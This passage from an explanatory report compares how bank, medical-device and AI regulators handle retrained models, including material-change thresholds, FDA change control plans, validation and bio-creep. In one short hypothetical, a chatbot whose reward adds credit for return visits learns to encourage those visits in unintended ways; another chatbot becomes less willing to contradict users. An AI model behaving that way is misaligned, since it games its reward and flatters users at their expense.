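Some respondents wanted lighter treatment for such recalibrations and warned that the rule could deter banks from using machine learning. The EBA replied that credit risk, unlike market risk, is not supposed to change often, so the parameters of a credit model should generally be stable. It said a bank that updates its model frequently should analyse why. The EBA therefore questions whether the model should be changing so often, whereas OSFI asks institutions to decide which updates matter. The EBA's challenge is reasonable for loan defaults, which take months or years to appear, but it would not work for fraud, which changes much faster.

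Counting too many changes as material caused problems under the 2014 rules. The EBA found that applications for permission had strained supervisors' resources and delayed improvements to models, and industry respondents described approvals that took several years. So a strict rule can keep a defective model in use while its replacement waits for approval. The EBA's draft therefore moves many kinds of change from permission to notification unless they breach a threshold.

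However, the EBA decided against relying on numerical thresholds alone. If it had, about 70 per cent of the changes that had counted as material over the previous three years would no longer have done so, a reduction the EBA called unwarranted. Some of those changes probably didn't need full approval, since the EBA also thought the old lists caught too many. But with a reduction that large, thresholds alone seem to miss much of what supervisors care about. One reason, according to the EBA, is that a fundamental change in how a model ranks borrowers may not affect capital until a different stage of the business cycle.

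It therefore keeps a shorter list of changes that always need permission. The list includes replacing a simple linear model with a neural network, because the new model is harder to interpret and challenge. It also includes any change that fundamentally alters the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across risk grades. But the bank chooses how to measure that alteration and what level counts as fundamental, so even the most numerical of these regimes leaves part of the decision to the bank.

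### Tests based on safety and purpose

Device regulators mostly avoid fixed percentages. Under the FDA's rules for devices cleared through the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change to the device's intended use. The word "could" means the manufacturer has to consider foreseeable harm before it has evidence of actual harm.

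The FDA explained how to apply the test to software in its 2017 guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*. The manufacturer considers whether the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, whether it alters a safeguard against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect clinical performance. A change made only to restore the device to its cleared specification does not normally need a new submission. A large improvement may need one, because the test covers significant effects, whether good or bad. The manufacturer compares the changed device with the most recently cleared version, and should consider changes together as well as separately. The effects of small retrainings of the X-ray model therefore add up until the FDA clears a new version.

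The manufacturer first decides whether an update needs a new clearance. If it decides that a retrained X-ray model does not, it records its reasons and releases the update, and the FDA might not see those reasons until an inspection. In its 2019 paper on adaptive software, the FDA said that under this approach a manufacturer would need a new submission for a major change to the algorithm or a significant effect on performance. It did not say how many points of accuracy would be significant. This flexible test suits devices whose errors have very different consequences, but two careful manufacturers could reach opposite conclusions about the same update.

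A model's intended use can change in ways that no measurement of the model would reveal. Suppose the X-ray manufacturer changes no parameters but starts advertising the software as a way to decide which scans a radiologist can skip. Previously, if the software missed a collapsed lung, the scan stayed in the queue and a radiologist found the problem later. Now a radiologist might never look at that scan. The model is still locked, but the evidence behind its clearance no longer covers how hospitals use it.

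The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

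The Act sets no general percentage threshold either, but providers have to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If unplanned retraining lowered the X-ray model's accuracy well below the stated level, the manufacturer would find it hard to argue that compliance was unaffected. Spreading the decline over several small updates would not help the manufacturer, because changes are measured from the initial assessment. The definition also covers changes made by others, so a hospital that substantially modified a high-risk system for its own patients could take on the legal duties of a provider. It therefore has a strong reason to ask the manufacturer before retraining the system.

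### Changes that an average conceals

A trigger based on average accuracy can miss the kind of decline that the retrained X-ray model showed on bedside scans. Suppose the fraud model misses 10 per cent of fraud against customers of every age, and customers over 70 suffer a tenth of all fraud. After an update, the model misses 9 per cent for younger customers and 19 per cent for those over 70. The overall figure is still 10 per cent (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 19), so the update does not set off the trigger, even though the share of fraud missed among older customers has almost doubled.

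The EU's capital thresholds have the same weakness, since lower figures for some borrowers can offset higher ones for others. Under the FDA's test, a comparable decline for one group of patients could well count as a significant effect on safety, but only a manufacturer that breaks down its results by group will notice it. The AI Act helps somewhat, because providers must document the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend it to be used. Under OSFI's and the PRA's approaches, the outcome depends on whether the firm included groups in its criteria.

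Separate limits for each group would help, but they produce false alarms. If a bank checks 20 independent groups, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. A bank that retrained nightly would soon start ignoring the alarms. It would do better to choose a few groups in advance, based on who would suffer most from an error, and collect enough cases from each group to measure its results reliably.

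A model's behaviour can also change while its accuracy stays the same for everyone. Suppose the X-ray model finds 900 of 1,000 collapsed lungs both before and after retraining, but the new version misses 60 that the old one found and finds 60 that the old one missed. Radiologists who have used the software for a year have learned which scans it handles badly, and some of what they learned is now wrong.

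A measure in the EBA's draft would reveal this. When a bank changes its definition of default, the EBA wants it to count every borrower whose classification changes, in either direction, and divide by the number of defaults before the change. Applied to the X-ray model, the same method gives 120 changed results divided by 900 earlier detections, or about 13 per cent, whereas comparing scores gives zero. Any limit on this measure would have to be above zero, because retraining a neural network usually alters some answers even when nothing important has changed. The EBA lets each bank set its own limit because it considers models and portfolios too varied for a single figure.

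This method is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot's wording varies even when the model has not changed. The developer would first have to choose behaviours to count, such as correcting a user who is wrong. A new version could score the same on a test of medical facts but be much less likely to contradict a user who has already decided to take two medicines together.

A third kind of change affects what the model learns to do. Developers often train a chatbot to increase a score called a reward. Suppose a developer has based the reward on thumbs-up ratings and now adds credit when the user returns the next day. The model's architecture, number of parameters and purpose stay the same, and the first version trained on the new reward may behave almost exactly like the previous version. After several rounds of training, though, the chatbot may have learned to encourage return visits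 in ways that nobody intended.

Criteria based on measured results will detect a change of reward late, if at all, and criteria based on architecture will miss it entirely. A better precedent is the EBA's list for capital models, which requires a bank to get permission before switching the kind of data that determines how its model ranks borrowers, for instance from defaults among its own customers to ratings by an outside agency. The bank needs permission whatever the effect on capital, because the switch significantly affects how people should interpret the finished model. A change of reward should be treated the same way because it also replaces what the model is learning to predict or achieve.

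A similar change to the fraud model is easier to overlook. If a manager tells the analysts to mark a payment as fraud only when the customer confirms it, the training labels change immediately, even though no engineer has touched the software. The bank should count that instruction as a change to the model and review it before the next retraining.

### Changing the criterion itself

A bank that sets its own trigger for review can also change it. If reviews of the fraud model keep interrupting the nightly updates, someone will suggest raising the limit from one point to two. That may be reasonable, particularly if most of the alarms were false, but the people who want fewer interruptions should not make the decision alone.

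The EBA's draft partly addresses this. A bank would have to notify its supervisor two months before removing a validation test for a capital model or making the test's pass mark more lenient, but it could report stricter tests afterwards. However, it could also report changes to its material change policy afterwards, and that policy is where it would normally record its own limits for what counts as fundamental. A bank could therefore loosen those limits before telling its supervisor. OSFI's reply to the Canadian institutions contains no specific safeguard against this, but an institution can add one by requiring its independent reviewers to approve any change to the trigger, as they would a material change to the model.

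## Approving changes before they are made

The manufacturer of the X-ray model knows before its first sale that it will retrain the model every few months. Under the FDA's ordinary rules, the manufacturer would need a new clearance for every retraining that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if it used the same method each time. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the problem to a system in which the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use.

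In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer describes the updates it intends to make to a device and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and if it authorises both, the manufacturer can release any update that follows the plan without a new application. Patients may then depend on a version of the model that nobody at the FDA has examined, so a badly written plan can do more damage than a badly judged update.

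### What Congress allowed

The FDA proposed such plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers devices with premarket approval or a 510(k) clearance, whether or not they contain AI. For De Novo devices, the FDA relies on its separate power to classify new kinds of device.

Section 515C requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A manufacturer therefore can't get a weak X-ray model onto the market by promising that retraining will improve it. After the changes, a device cleared through 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to the older product the FDA compared it with.

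Congress also restricted which version of a model competitors can use as the point of comparison in their own 510(k)s. If the manufacturer retrains the X-ray model five times under its plan, a rival must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, not with the fifth update. Otherwise the FDA could clear products because they resembled something it had never reviewed. Rivals can use the updated model once the manufacturer obtains a new clearance that includes the changes.

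The statute leaves the contents of a plan largely to the FDA, which published final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts in both versions: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Manufacturers may propose another approach because the guidance is not binding. Once the FDA authorises a plan, however, the plan binds the manufacturer. Releasing an update that departs from it would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded in law, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

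### What goes into a plan

The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer wants to be able to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and making each change specific enough to test. A reviewer could assess "retrain the existing network on new adult scans to find more collapsed lungs", but "improve accuracy" would be too vague.

In its 2024 text, the FDA mentions several kinds of change that may be suitable for approval in advance. A manufacturer might retrain a model on more data of the same type, or make it compatible with another company's X-ray machines. It might also improve the model for a group of patients for whom it previously had too little data, provided the group was already within the authorised population.

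The modification protocol sets out the method for each change, beginning with data. The manufacturer explains how it will collect new cases, who will establish the correct answers (the reference standard) and how it will keep test cases away from the engineers who train the model. Test cases should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. The FDA also asks whether errors in the reference standard might be correlated with the model's errors. This matters for any model trained on feedback. Radiologists who have seen the model's flag, for example, may repeat its mistake, and the test would then count the mistake as a correct answer.

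The manufacturer states which parts of the model retraining can change and what will trigger it, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift. It also explains how it will limit overfitting, in which a model learns its training cases so closely that it does worse on new ones.

The manufacturer then sets out how it will evaluate the new version, including the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it, so that small declines cannot add up unnoticed. It also has to check that the change hasn't worsened performance it was not meant to affect, so a plan to reduce false alarms also needs a limit on missed cases.

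The protocol ends with the update procedure, which describes how the manufacturer will deliver the new version to hospitals, inform users, check cybersecurity and monitor performance after release. The FDA suggests a table linking each planned change to the methods that apply to it, so that a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits of each change against its risks, including bias, and then considers the changes together. Considering them together can reveal problems that separate assessments miss. For example, retraining might make the X-ray model more sensitive to faint signs of a collapsed lung, while a newly compatible machine might produce grainier images. Each change could be acceptable alone, but the more sensitive model might raise many false alarms on the grainier images.

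### What a plan cannot authorise

A manufacturer cannot use a plan to change the device's intended use. The FDA gives an example close to the X-ray model, in which software moves chest X-rays up a radiologist's queue when a feeding tube seems to be misplaced. The fictional manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the software to find more misplaced tubes and to add X-ray machines. When the manufacturer also trains the software to detect collapsed lungs, it needs a new submission because the plan did not include that function, even though the function is as accurate as the old one.

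The same usually applies to the indications for use, which describe the condition and patients a device is for. The FDA will consider narrow exceptions, such as naming an additional device that works with the software. In another FDA example, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions can't become a product for patients under an existing plan, because people without medical training would use it in ways the FDA didn't consider in its original review.

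Even when a manufacturer's plan permits a change, the manufacturer must make it using the method the plan describes. The FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that retrains ventilator software for a patient group named in its plan, but has to use a different reference standard from the one it promised. The manufacturer needs a new submission, even though the plan includes the change. Without this rule, a manufacturer could wait until after training and choose the reference standard that made its new version look best, though the rule may seem harsh when the substitute standard is better.

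A manufacturer also can't rely on an authorised plan to loosen the plan itself. The FDA expects most changes to an authorised plan to need a new submission, which is stricter than the EBA's draft rule for changes to a bank's own material change policy.

### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA allows manufacturers to propose automatic updates, including continual learning. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on its 2024 guidance, agency staff confirmed that the guidance applies to continuously learning devices and encouraged manufacturers to discuss plans for these devices with the agency before applying. The FDA suggests setting boundaries on what automatic updates can do, and says it will weigh the device's benefits and risks and its own experience with similar plans. The guidance also covers generative AI devices but makes no recommendations specific to them.

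This is an invitation to apply, with no promise of approval. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review of rules for another group of devices, interprets the August 2025 version as not giving blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of models. Since each update must meet pass marks set in advance, a continually learning device would need software that tested every candidate version and blocked those that failed. It would also need a steady supply of test cases with trustworthy answers, which would probably be harder to provide than the software.

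If a plan allows site-specific updates, the labelling should describe the version each site has. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer may release a version retrained for patients with a particular disorder only at the sites where it applies.

Testing is the main obstacle to giving every hospital its own X-ray model. A hospital that sees 30 collapsed lungs a year has too few cases to measure its own version's detection rate precisely. If the true rate is 90 per cent, the standard error with 30 cases is about 5.5 percentage points, so a serious local decline could be mistaken for chance variation. A regional version for 20 similar hospitals would be much easier to test.

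### What users learn, and what happens after a failure

The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users that a device contains machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, how well the device now performs and what data support the change. It should leave out planned changes that haven't been released, because users might think they were already in place. If a device must carry a unique device identifier, any update that creates a new version or model requires a new identifier.

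The FDA also wants a public summary of the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements. The 2024 text leaves it to each plan whether users can read the new labelling before installing an update, or decline the update. A radiologist who knows where the old X-ray model tends to fail has good reason to want the new labelling before the update.

If a version fails its pass marks, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the version out of use. An exception applies when an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan. For instance, if a file transfer corrupted 50 test images, the manufacturer could repair them and run the test again. The exception is sensible, but manufacturers could use it as an excuse to repeat a test until the model passes. To release a failed version, a manufacturer must ask the FDA for a separate authorisation.

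The rules for failure after release are looser. Congress allowed the FDA to require notification when a device does not function as intended under its plan. In the 2024 text, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have rollback criteria "if applicable", but does not specify when a rollback is necessary. A good plan should therefore include its own stopping rule.

### A draft plan for the X-ray model

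The following plan and its numbers are invented, and the plan is much shorter than a real one. A manufacturer would have to justify each number with clinical evidence.

| Part of the plan | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain the existing network on new adult chest scans, at most four times a year. Add X-ray machines that meet a written image specification. |
| Excluded changes | New conditions, new patient groups, a different network design, separate versions for individual hospitals, and any use that lets radiologists skip unflagged scans. |
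| Training data | Use scans from at least 20 hospitals, including a random sample of scans the model did not flag. Use a radiologist's response as a label only if a second radiologist, who has not seen the flag, agrees. |
| Test data | Use 600 standard and 400 bedside scans that show a collapsed lung, plus 4,000 scans that do not. Take them from hospitals that supply no training data. A CT scan or three radiologists working without the model establish each answer. |
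| Acceptance limits | Find at least 88 per cent of collapsed lungs in each group. Flag no more than 5 per cent of the other scans. Stay within 2 points of both the original and the current version in each group. |
| Release | An engineer and an independent reviewer both sign. All hospitals receive the same version and a notice of what changed. |
| Stopping rule | Do not release a version that fails any limit. After two failures in a row, stop retraining until the reviewer finds the cause. If a monthly check finds that the released version misses more than 15 per cent of confirmed cases in either group, restore the previous version. |

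These limits would block the retrained version described earlier, which appeared to be an improvement but found only 60 of 100 collapsed lungs on bedside scans, compared with 860 of 900 on standard scans. At the same rates, it would find about 573 of the 600 standard cases here and 240 of the 400 bedside cases, far below the bedside limit of 352.

The new mix of test cases also changes the average. For the same two versions of the model, the total rose from 900 to 920 on the earlier test but would fall from 900 to about 813 on this one. A manufacturer that can choose the mix after training can therefore choose whether its model appears to improve, so the plan should fix the mix in advance.

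The number of bedside cases matters too. Suppose a retrained version has become worse and truly finds only 84 per cent of collapsed lungs on bedside scans. It would still reach the 88 per cent limit about 17 per cent of the time in a test of 100 cases, but only about 2 per cent of the time in a test of 400. The larger test would also fail fewer good versions. A version that truly finds 90 per cent would fail about 8 per cent of the time with 400 cases, compared with 20 per cent with 100.

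The restriction on radiologists' responses makes the plan expensive, because the manufacturer can't treat every click as a label and has to pay for second opinions. It could relax the rule for training data and keep the test data independent, since a poor training label does less harm if a reliable test can detect its effects. Relaxing the rule for test data would defeat the purpose of the plan.

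### How many manufacturers use these plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4 per cent) had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The first of these plans dates from the third quarter of 2023, but the FDA had accepted at least one before then. That plan was for Caption Guidance, authorised in February 2020, which helps users capture ultrasound images of the heart.

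Public information about the plans is incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90 per cent of them, a modification protocol for 83 per cent and an impact assessment for 72 per cent. About three-quarters included a plan for notifying users. Of those, 70 per cent relied on labelling or instructions, 33 per cent on notices in the software's interface and 30 per cent on direct contact with users. A busy radiologist is much more likely to see a notice on the screen than a revised instruction manual. The percentages measure whether a list of changes exists, so readers can learn little from them about which changes the FDA has been willing to accept.

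Fibresolve is software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same overall targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of true cases found) and specificity (the share of people without the disease correctly ruled out). The maker used each patient's data in no more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for subgroups. Fibresolve remained a locked model throughout, and the new version replaced the old one after testing.

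The FDA's guidance allows for continual learning, but manufacturers appear to have mostly stayed with periodic retraining or fixed models. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for managing adaptive medical AI, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026, and that marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and conclude that the barriers remain unidentified. Timing must be part of the explanation, since the first final guidance came out near the end of the study's second year. FDA staff also explained in the webinar that a manufacturer will generally need a new submission to add a plan to an existing device. Some manufacturers may prefer to decide that each small update isn't significant, which requires no plan. And a manufacturer that makes promises in a plan takes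 on a legal risk if it later breaks them.

Any manufacturers of computer-aided detection software that hoped for an exemption from 510(k) review had another reason to wait. The FDA recently denied a petition for that exemption. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* interprets the denial as reaffirming that change plans are the agency's preferred method. The decision may increase their use in radiology.

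### Similar schemes in other countries

The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, published joint guiding principles for these plans in October 2023. Under the principles, plans should be focused and bounded, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that planned modifications should be clearly defined and verifiable. The principles help a manufacturer write one plan that reviewers in three countries can understand, but they are not binding and do not make one country's authorisation valid in another.

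Japan's IDATEN scheme, which covers all kinds of medical devices, began in 2020 after a 2019 change in the law. Once the regulator has confirmed a manufacturer's plan for changing its device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes after notifying the regulator, without applying for approval of each one. These notifications give the regulator a running record of new versions. Under the American system, the manufacturer keeps that record, and the FDA may first learn the details during an inspection or in the next marketing submission. The FDA wants that submission to summarize earlier changes but does not intend to review their adequacy again.

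To use the EU AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance, the provider must describe the changes and their effect on performance in its technical documentation. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. One notified body might accept "periodic retraining with new scans", while another might demand a full protocol with numerical limits.

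The exemption also applies only to the AI Act, so an update could still count as a significant change under the Medical Device Regulation and need assessment there. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's December 2025 proposal would add change plans to device law too. That proposal was still under negotiation in late August 2026.

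Freyer and colleagues also report that in July 2026 the EU adopted a law delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices until August 2028. In that law, lawmakers rejected moving devices out of the main high-risk rules, although the device reform could still do so. Instead, they allowed the Commission to limit duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, with a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the detailed rules. A manufacturer writing a European plan today therefore does not yet know exactly which duties will apply.

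### Recalibration within limits at banks

Banks have no exact equivalent of a PCCP, though some rules for capital models work in a similar way. The EBA's draft, for instance, would let a bank make routine recalibrations without prior notice if they stayed below the draft's thresholds. The regulator would thus permit a kind of change in advance and limit its effect on capital. But it would set the same categories of change for every bank, whereas the FDA authorises a plan for a specific device.

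EU insurance law is closer to the medical device approach. Under the Solvency II directive of 2009, when a supervisor approves an insurer's internal model for calculating capital, it also approves the insurer's policy for changing that model. The insurer can then make minor changes under the policy without prior approval, but needs it for major changes and for any change to the policy. The policy mainly sorts changes by importance, so it doesn't have to include a training method and pass marks for each one.

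The bank would have to create its own plan of this kind for the fraud model. Its independent reviewers could approve the nightly retraining procedure once, with a fixed source of data, a fixed network design and limits on missed fraud and blocked customers. Any retrained version within those limits could go live automatically, but changing the limits would need new approval. This would satisfy much of what OSFI and the PRA expect for models that change themselves. However, no supervisor would have authorised the plan, and the reviewers would still work for the bank, which benefits from faster updates.

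### When feedback brings a change that nobody planned

Freyer and colleagues object that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating them is often impossible for innovative AI devices. They add that, in American experience, a plan's real flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. Their group includes someone from Philips, a medical device maker, so the group has an interest in wider permission, but the problem is real. For example, a manufacturer can plan to retrain a model on radiologists' responses without knowing that several hospitals will later tell radiologists to accept borderline flags to save time. The software and the retraining method would stay the same, but the model would start to learn from a different kind of judgement.

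A regulator can limit results instead of trying to predict causes. Under the draft X-ray plan, a version fails if the new responses make the model miss more collapsed lungs on bedside scans, whatever the reason, so nobody has to foresee the hospitals' instruction. Every plan that permits retraining relies on this approach to some extent. Nobody can specify the new weights in advance, so the FDA authorises a way of producing and testing them.

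The reply works less well when the test does not measure the harm. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient becomes unstable. The new version has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, but the manufacturer discovers that it can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The original measurements could not detect the new ability, and they would not have detected a harmful new behaviour either.

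The bank's automatic test may contain thousands of confirmed frauds from last month but no examples of a method that criminals invented this week. A version of the model that failed to detect the new method would still pass. Limits on results protect the bank only as far as the test cases resemble the payments the model will process.

This is a good reason to keep limits on the causes of change as well. A rule that allowed any change to the X-ray model, provided it passed the test, would let the manufacturer replace the network with one that failed in unfamiliar ways. If the manufacturer can only retrain the existing network on similar scans, the test has fewer kinds of failure to catch. This approach is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer can't list most of the uses that matter, let alone set a pass mark for each.

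Freyer and colleagues want European authorities to define the evidence, monitoring and triggers for reassessment that apply to changes outside an agreed plan. A manufacturer can do some of this within the plan. It can commit in advance that if it meets something it did not expect, such as a new hospital policy or a strange pattern of errors, it will stop retraining, keep or restore the last acceptable version, and ask for a new review.

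## Validating a model that does not stay fixed

Reviewers usually assume that the model they are validating will still be in use when they finish. But if a full review of the fraud model takes two weeks, the bank will have released fourteen newer versions by the time the reviewers write their report. The X-ray manufacturer has months between versions, but it needs test cases that are expensive to collect. For both, small errors in validation can also add up over a long series of updates.

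### What a bank's reviewers examine

SR 26-2 divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, reviewers can use other evidence under the Federal Reserve text, such as measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models. A reviewer of the fraud model should ask why it would learn anything about the 998,000 payments that nobody examined from the analysts' decisions on 2,000 suspicious ones. The answer stays the same from one night to the next, so reviewers can settle the question once and revisit it only if the bank changes how it selects payments for the analysts.

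In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened. Complaints arrive three weeks after a payment, so by the time the bank can judge the version that made a decision, about twenty newer versions have replaced it. The bank can instead run tonight's version on last month's payments, whose outcomes it mostly knows, though this tests the model on slightly old fraud. Ongoing monitoring continues this comparison in daily use, as the bank's products, customers and markets change.

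Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The agencies accept, however, that a bank may have to use a model before validating it, for example because of an urgent business need. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them and add controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The exception is sensible if criminals find a gap in the fraud model and the bank needs to close it quickly. But if the bank relied on the exception for nightly retraining, the exception would become permanent, because no version would stay in service long enough for a full validation.

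The agencies let the timing of validation depend on how often a model changes, so they leave this problem to the bank. One suitable control for the fraud model would be to let each new version score 5 per cent of payments on its first night while the old version scores the rest. This would delay any improvement by a day but reveal gross faults, such as a version that blocks three times as many payments. The bank would still have to wait weeks to learn how much fraud the new version had missed.

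### What counts as evidence for a device

Device regulators also want to know whether a correct output is useful in a clinic. In guidance that the FDA adopted in 2017, IMDRF separates analytical validation from clinical validation. For analytical validation, the manufacturer of the X-ray software would show that it processes images correctly and reliably. For example, it should read files from every supported machine and give the same result when given the same scan twice. For clinical validation, the manufacturer would show that the output serves its purpose among the intended patients in ordinary care. IMDRF also expects an accepted link between the output and the medical condition, and that link is not in doubt for a collapsed lung on an X-ray.

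The evidence for ContaCT, software that looks for a blocked large blood vessel in brain scans and alerts a specialist, is an example of such evidence. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports that the manufacturer compared the software's results with those of neuroradiologists and found a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 89 per cent. The manufacturer also found that the software notified the specialist significantly faster than standard care did.

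If the manufacturer retrained ContaCT, it could measure sensitivity again overnight on stored scans, but it would have to go back to hospitals to measure the effect on care. Part of the clinical evidence for most retrained versions will therefore come from an earlier version, which is reasonable as long as people use the new version in the same way. But if the new version raises twice as many false alarms, specialists may start to ignore it, and patients could wait longer even though sensitivity has risen.

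Banks rarely have to produce evidence of this last kind, and they can usually test a model on their own customers. A device maker has to obtain patient data from hospitals and pay experts to determine the correct answers. The maker's evidence for any one version is often better than a bank's, but it is much harder to renew when the model changes.

### Validating each version or the procedure that produces it

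One way to reduce the work is to validate the training procedure and then trust the versions it produces. Drug factories do something similar when they validate a production process and test samples from each batch instead of every pill. For a model, the argument needs four premises:

1. The bank or manufacturer keeps the procedure fixed, including its source of data and its training method.
2. The procedure has produced acceptable versions so far.
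3. Future data, including future feedback, will resemble the data from which it produced them.
4. An automatic test will stop most of the bad versions that the procedure still produces.

Reviewers can check most of a procedure from its code and records, but they also need to check the instructions given to the people who supply the feedback.

The procedure's past record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample size is the number of versions, not the number of payments or scans they have processed. If reviewers examine 20 versions in full and find all of them acceptable, the true share of bad versions could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the share is below 1 per cent, they would need about 300 acceptable versions in a row. The fraud model produces 300 versions in ten months, but an X-ray model that changes four times a year would take 75 years.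 These figures are optimistic because they treat versions as independent, when successive versions learn from largely the same data.

The hardest premise to defend is that future feedback will resemble past feedback. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) points out that existing methods for controlling errors across many updates assumed an unchanging source of data, which is unlikely over long periods. The model can also cause the data to change, for instance when clinicians learn to trust or distrust it. Banks have even less reason to expect stability because fraud changes so quickly.

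Feng and colleagues simulated what happens when the premise fails. They gave a cautious approval policy a series of proposed models that were worse than the current one on average but better at certain times, and the policy approved some of them. Sensitivity averaged 68.7 per cent over the whole simulation, compared with 71.2 per cent for a model that never changed. By the end the gap was 14 percentage points, although that figure depends partly on where in the cycle the simulation stopped.

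Feng later proposed a policy that adjusts its caution to recent results and can make the model abstain for a fixed penalty. In simulations, the policy learned to abstain when performance often dropped and to approve good updates quickly when the data were stable. Its guarantee still requires a fresh sample with correct answers at every step and a limit on how fast the data change. That limit is a milder version of the same premise, since next month must resemble this month but next year can be very different.

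Anyone who lets a model abstain also has to count the abstentions. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) tested a new prompt on a tool that explains software vulnerabilities. The share of explanations that matched the evidence seemed to rise from 56 to 72 per cent, partly because the tool more often cited nothing. Counting those cases as failures lowered the 72 per cent figure to 65 per cent.

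A good record can therefore justify lighter human review of each version, but each version still needs its own test. Reviewers should revalidate the procedure whenever the source of feedback changes. Between those reviews, the automatic test has to work as well on the hundredth version as it did on the first, and it might not for several reasons.

### Bio-creep

The fraud model's nightly losses added up unnoticed when the bank compared each version only with the last. This can happen even when every version has to pass a test, if the test tolerates a small loss. If ten successive versions each lose one percentage point of sensitivity and are approved, sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 per cent. Statisticians call this effect bio-creep in drug trials, where a company may only have to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug becomes the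 comparator for the next, the standard of effectiveness can fall.

Feng and colleagues studied whether medical software is prone to bio-creep, in which a series of approved changes, each slightly worse than the last, adds up to a large loss of performance. They simulated manufacturers that repeatedly proposed new versions of a yes-or-no diagnostic model. A new version was acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity was more than five percentage points below the comparator's and at least one was higher. They compared six approval policies and ran each simulation 50 times.

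The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations. In the first column of results, the proposed models gradually got worse. In the second, they improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. In the third, they generally improved because the manufacturer retrained on a growing supply of data.

| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, mixed proposals | Average sensitivity, improving proposals |
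|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version and limit the expected number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| As above, but allow more approvals after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

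Comparing each proposal only with the latest version produced bio-creep. The policy approved about nine updates, over which sensitivity and specificity each fell by roughly seven points. Each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, so the manufacturer could always show an improvement even as both declined over time.

Comparing each proposed update with the original version prevented most of that decline but worked badly on the mixed proposals. The original model there was poor, so almost any later version could beat it, and the policy approved updates that reversed earlier gains. The same can happen under a plan that compares each new version with both the original and the current one, as the FDA recommends. Suppose retraining has raised a model's sensitivity from 90 to 96 per cent, and the manufacturer's plan requires each new version to be no more than two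 points below both comparators. Four successive updates could lower sensitivity to 94, 92, 90 and then 88 per cent, and all would pass. Comparing each update with every approved version, or at least with the best one, prevents this.

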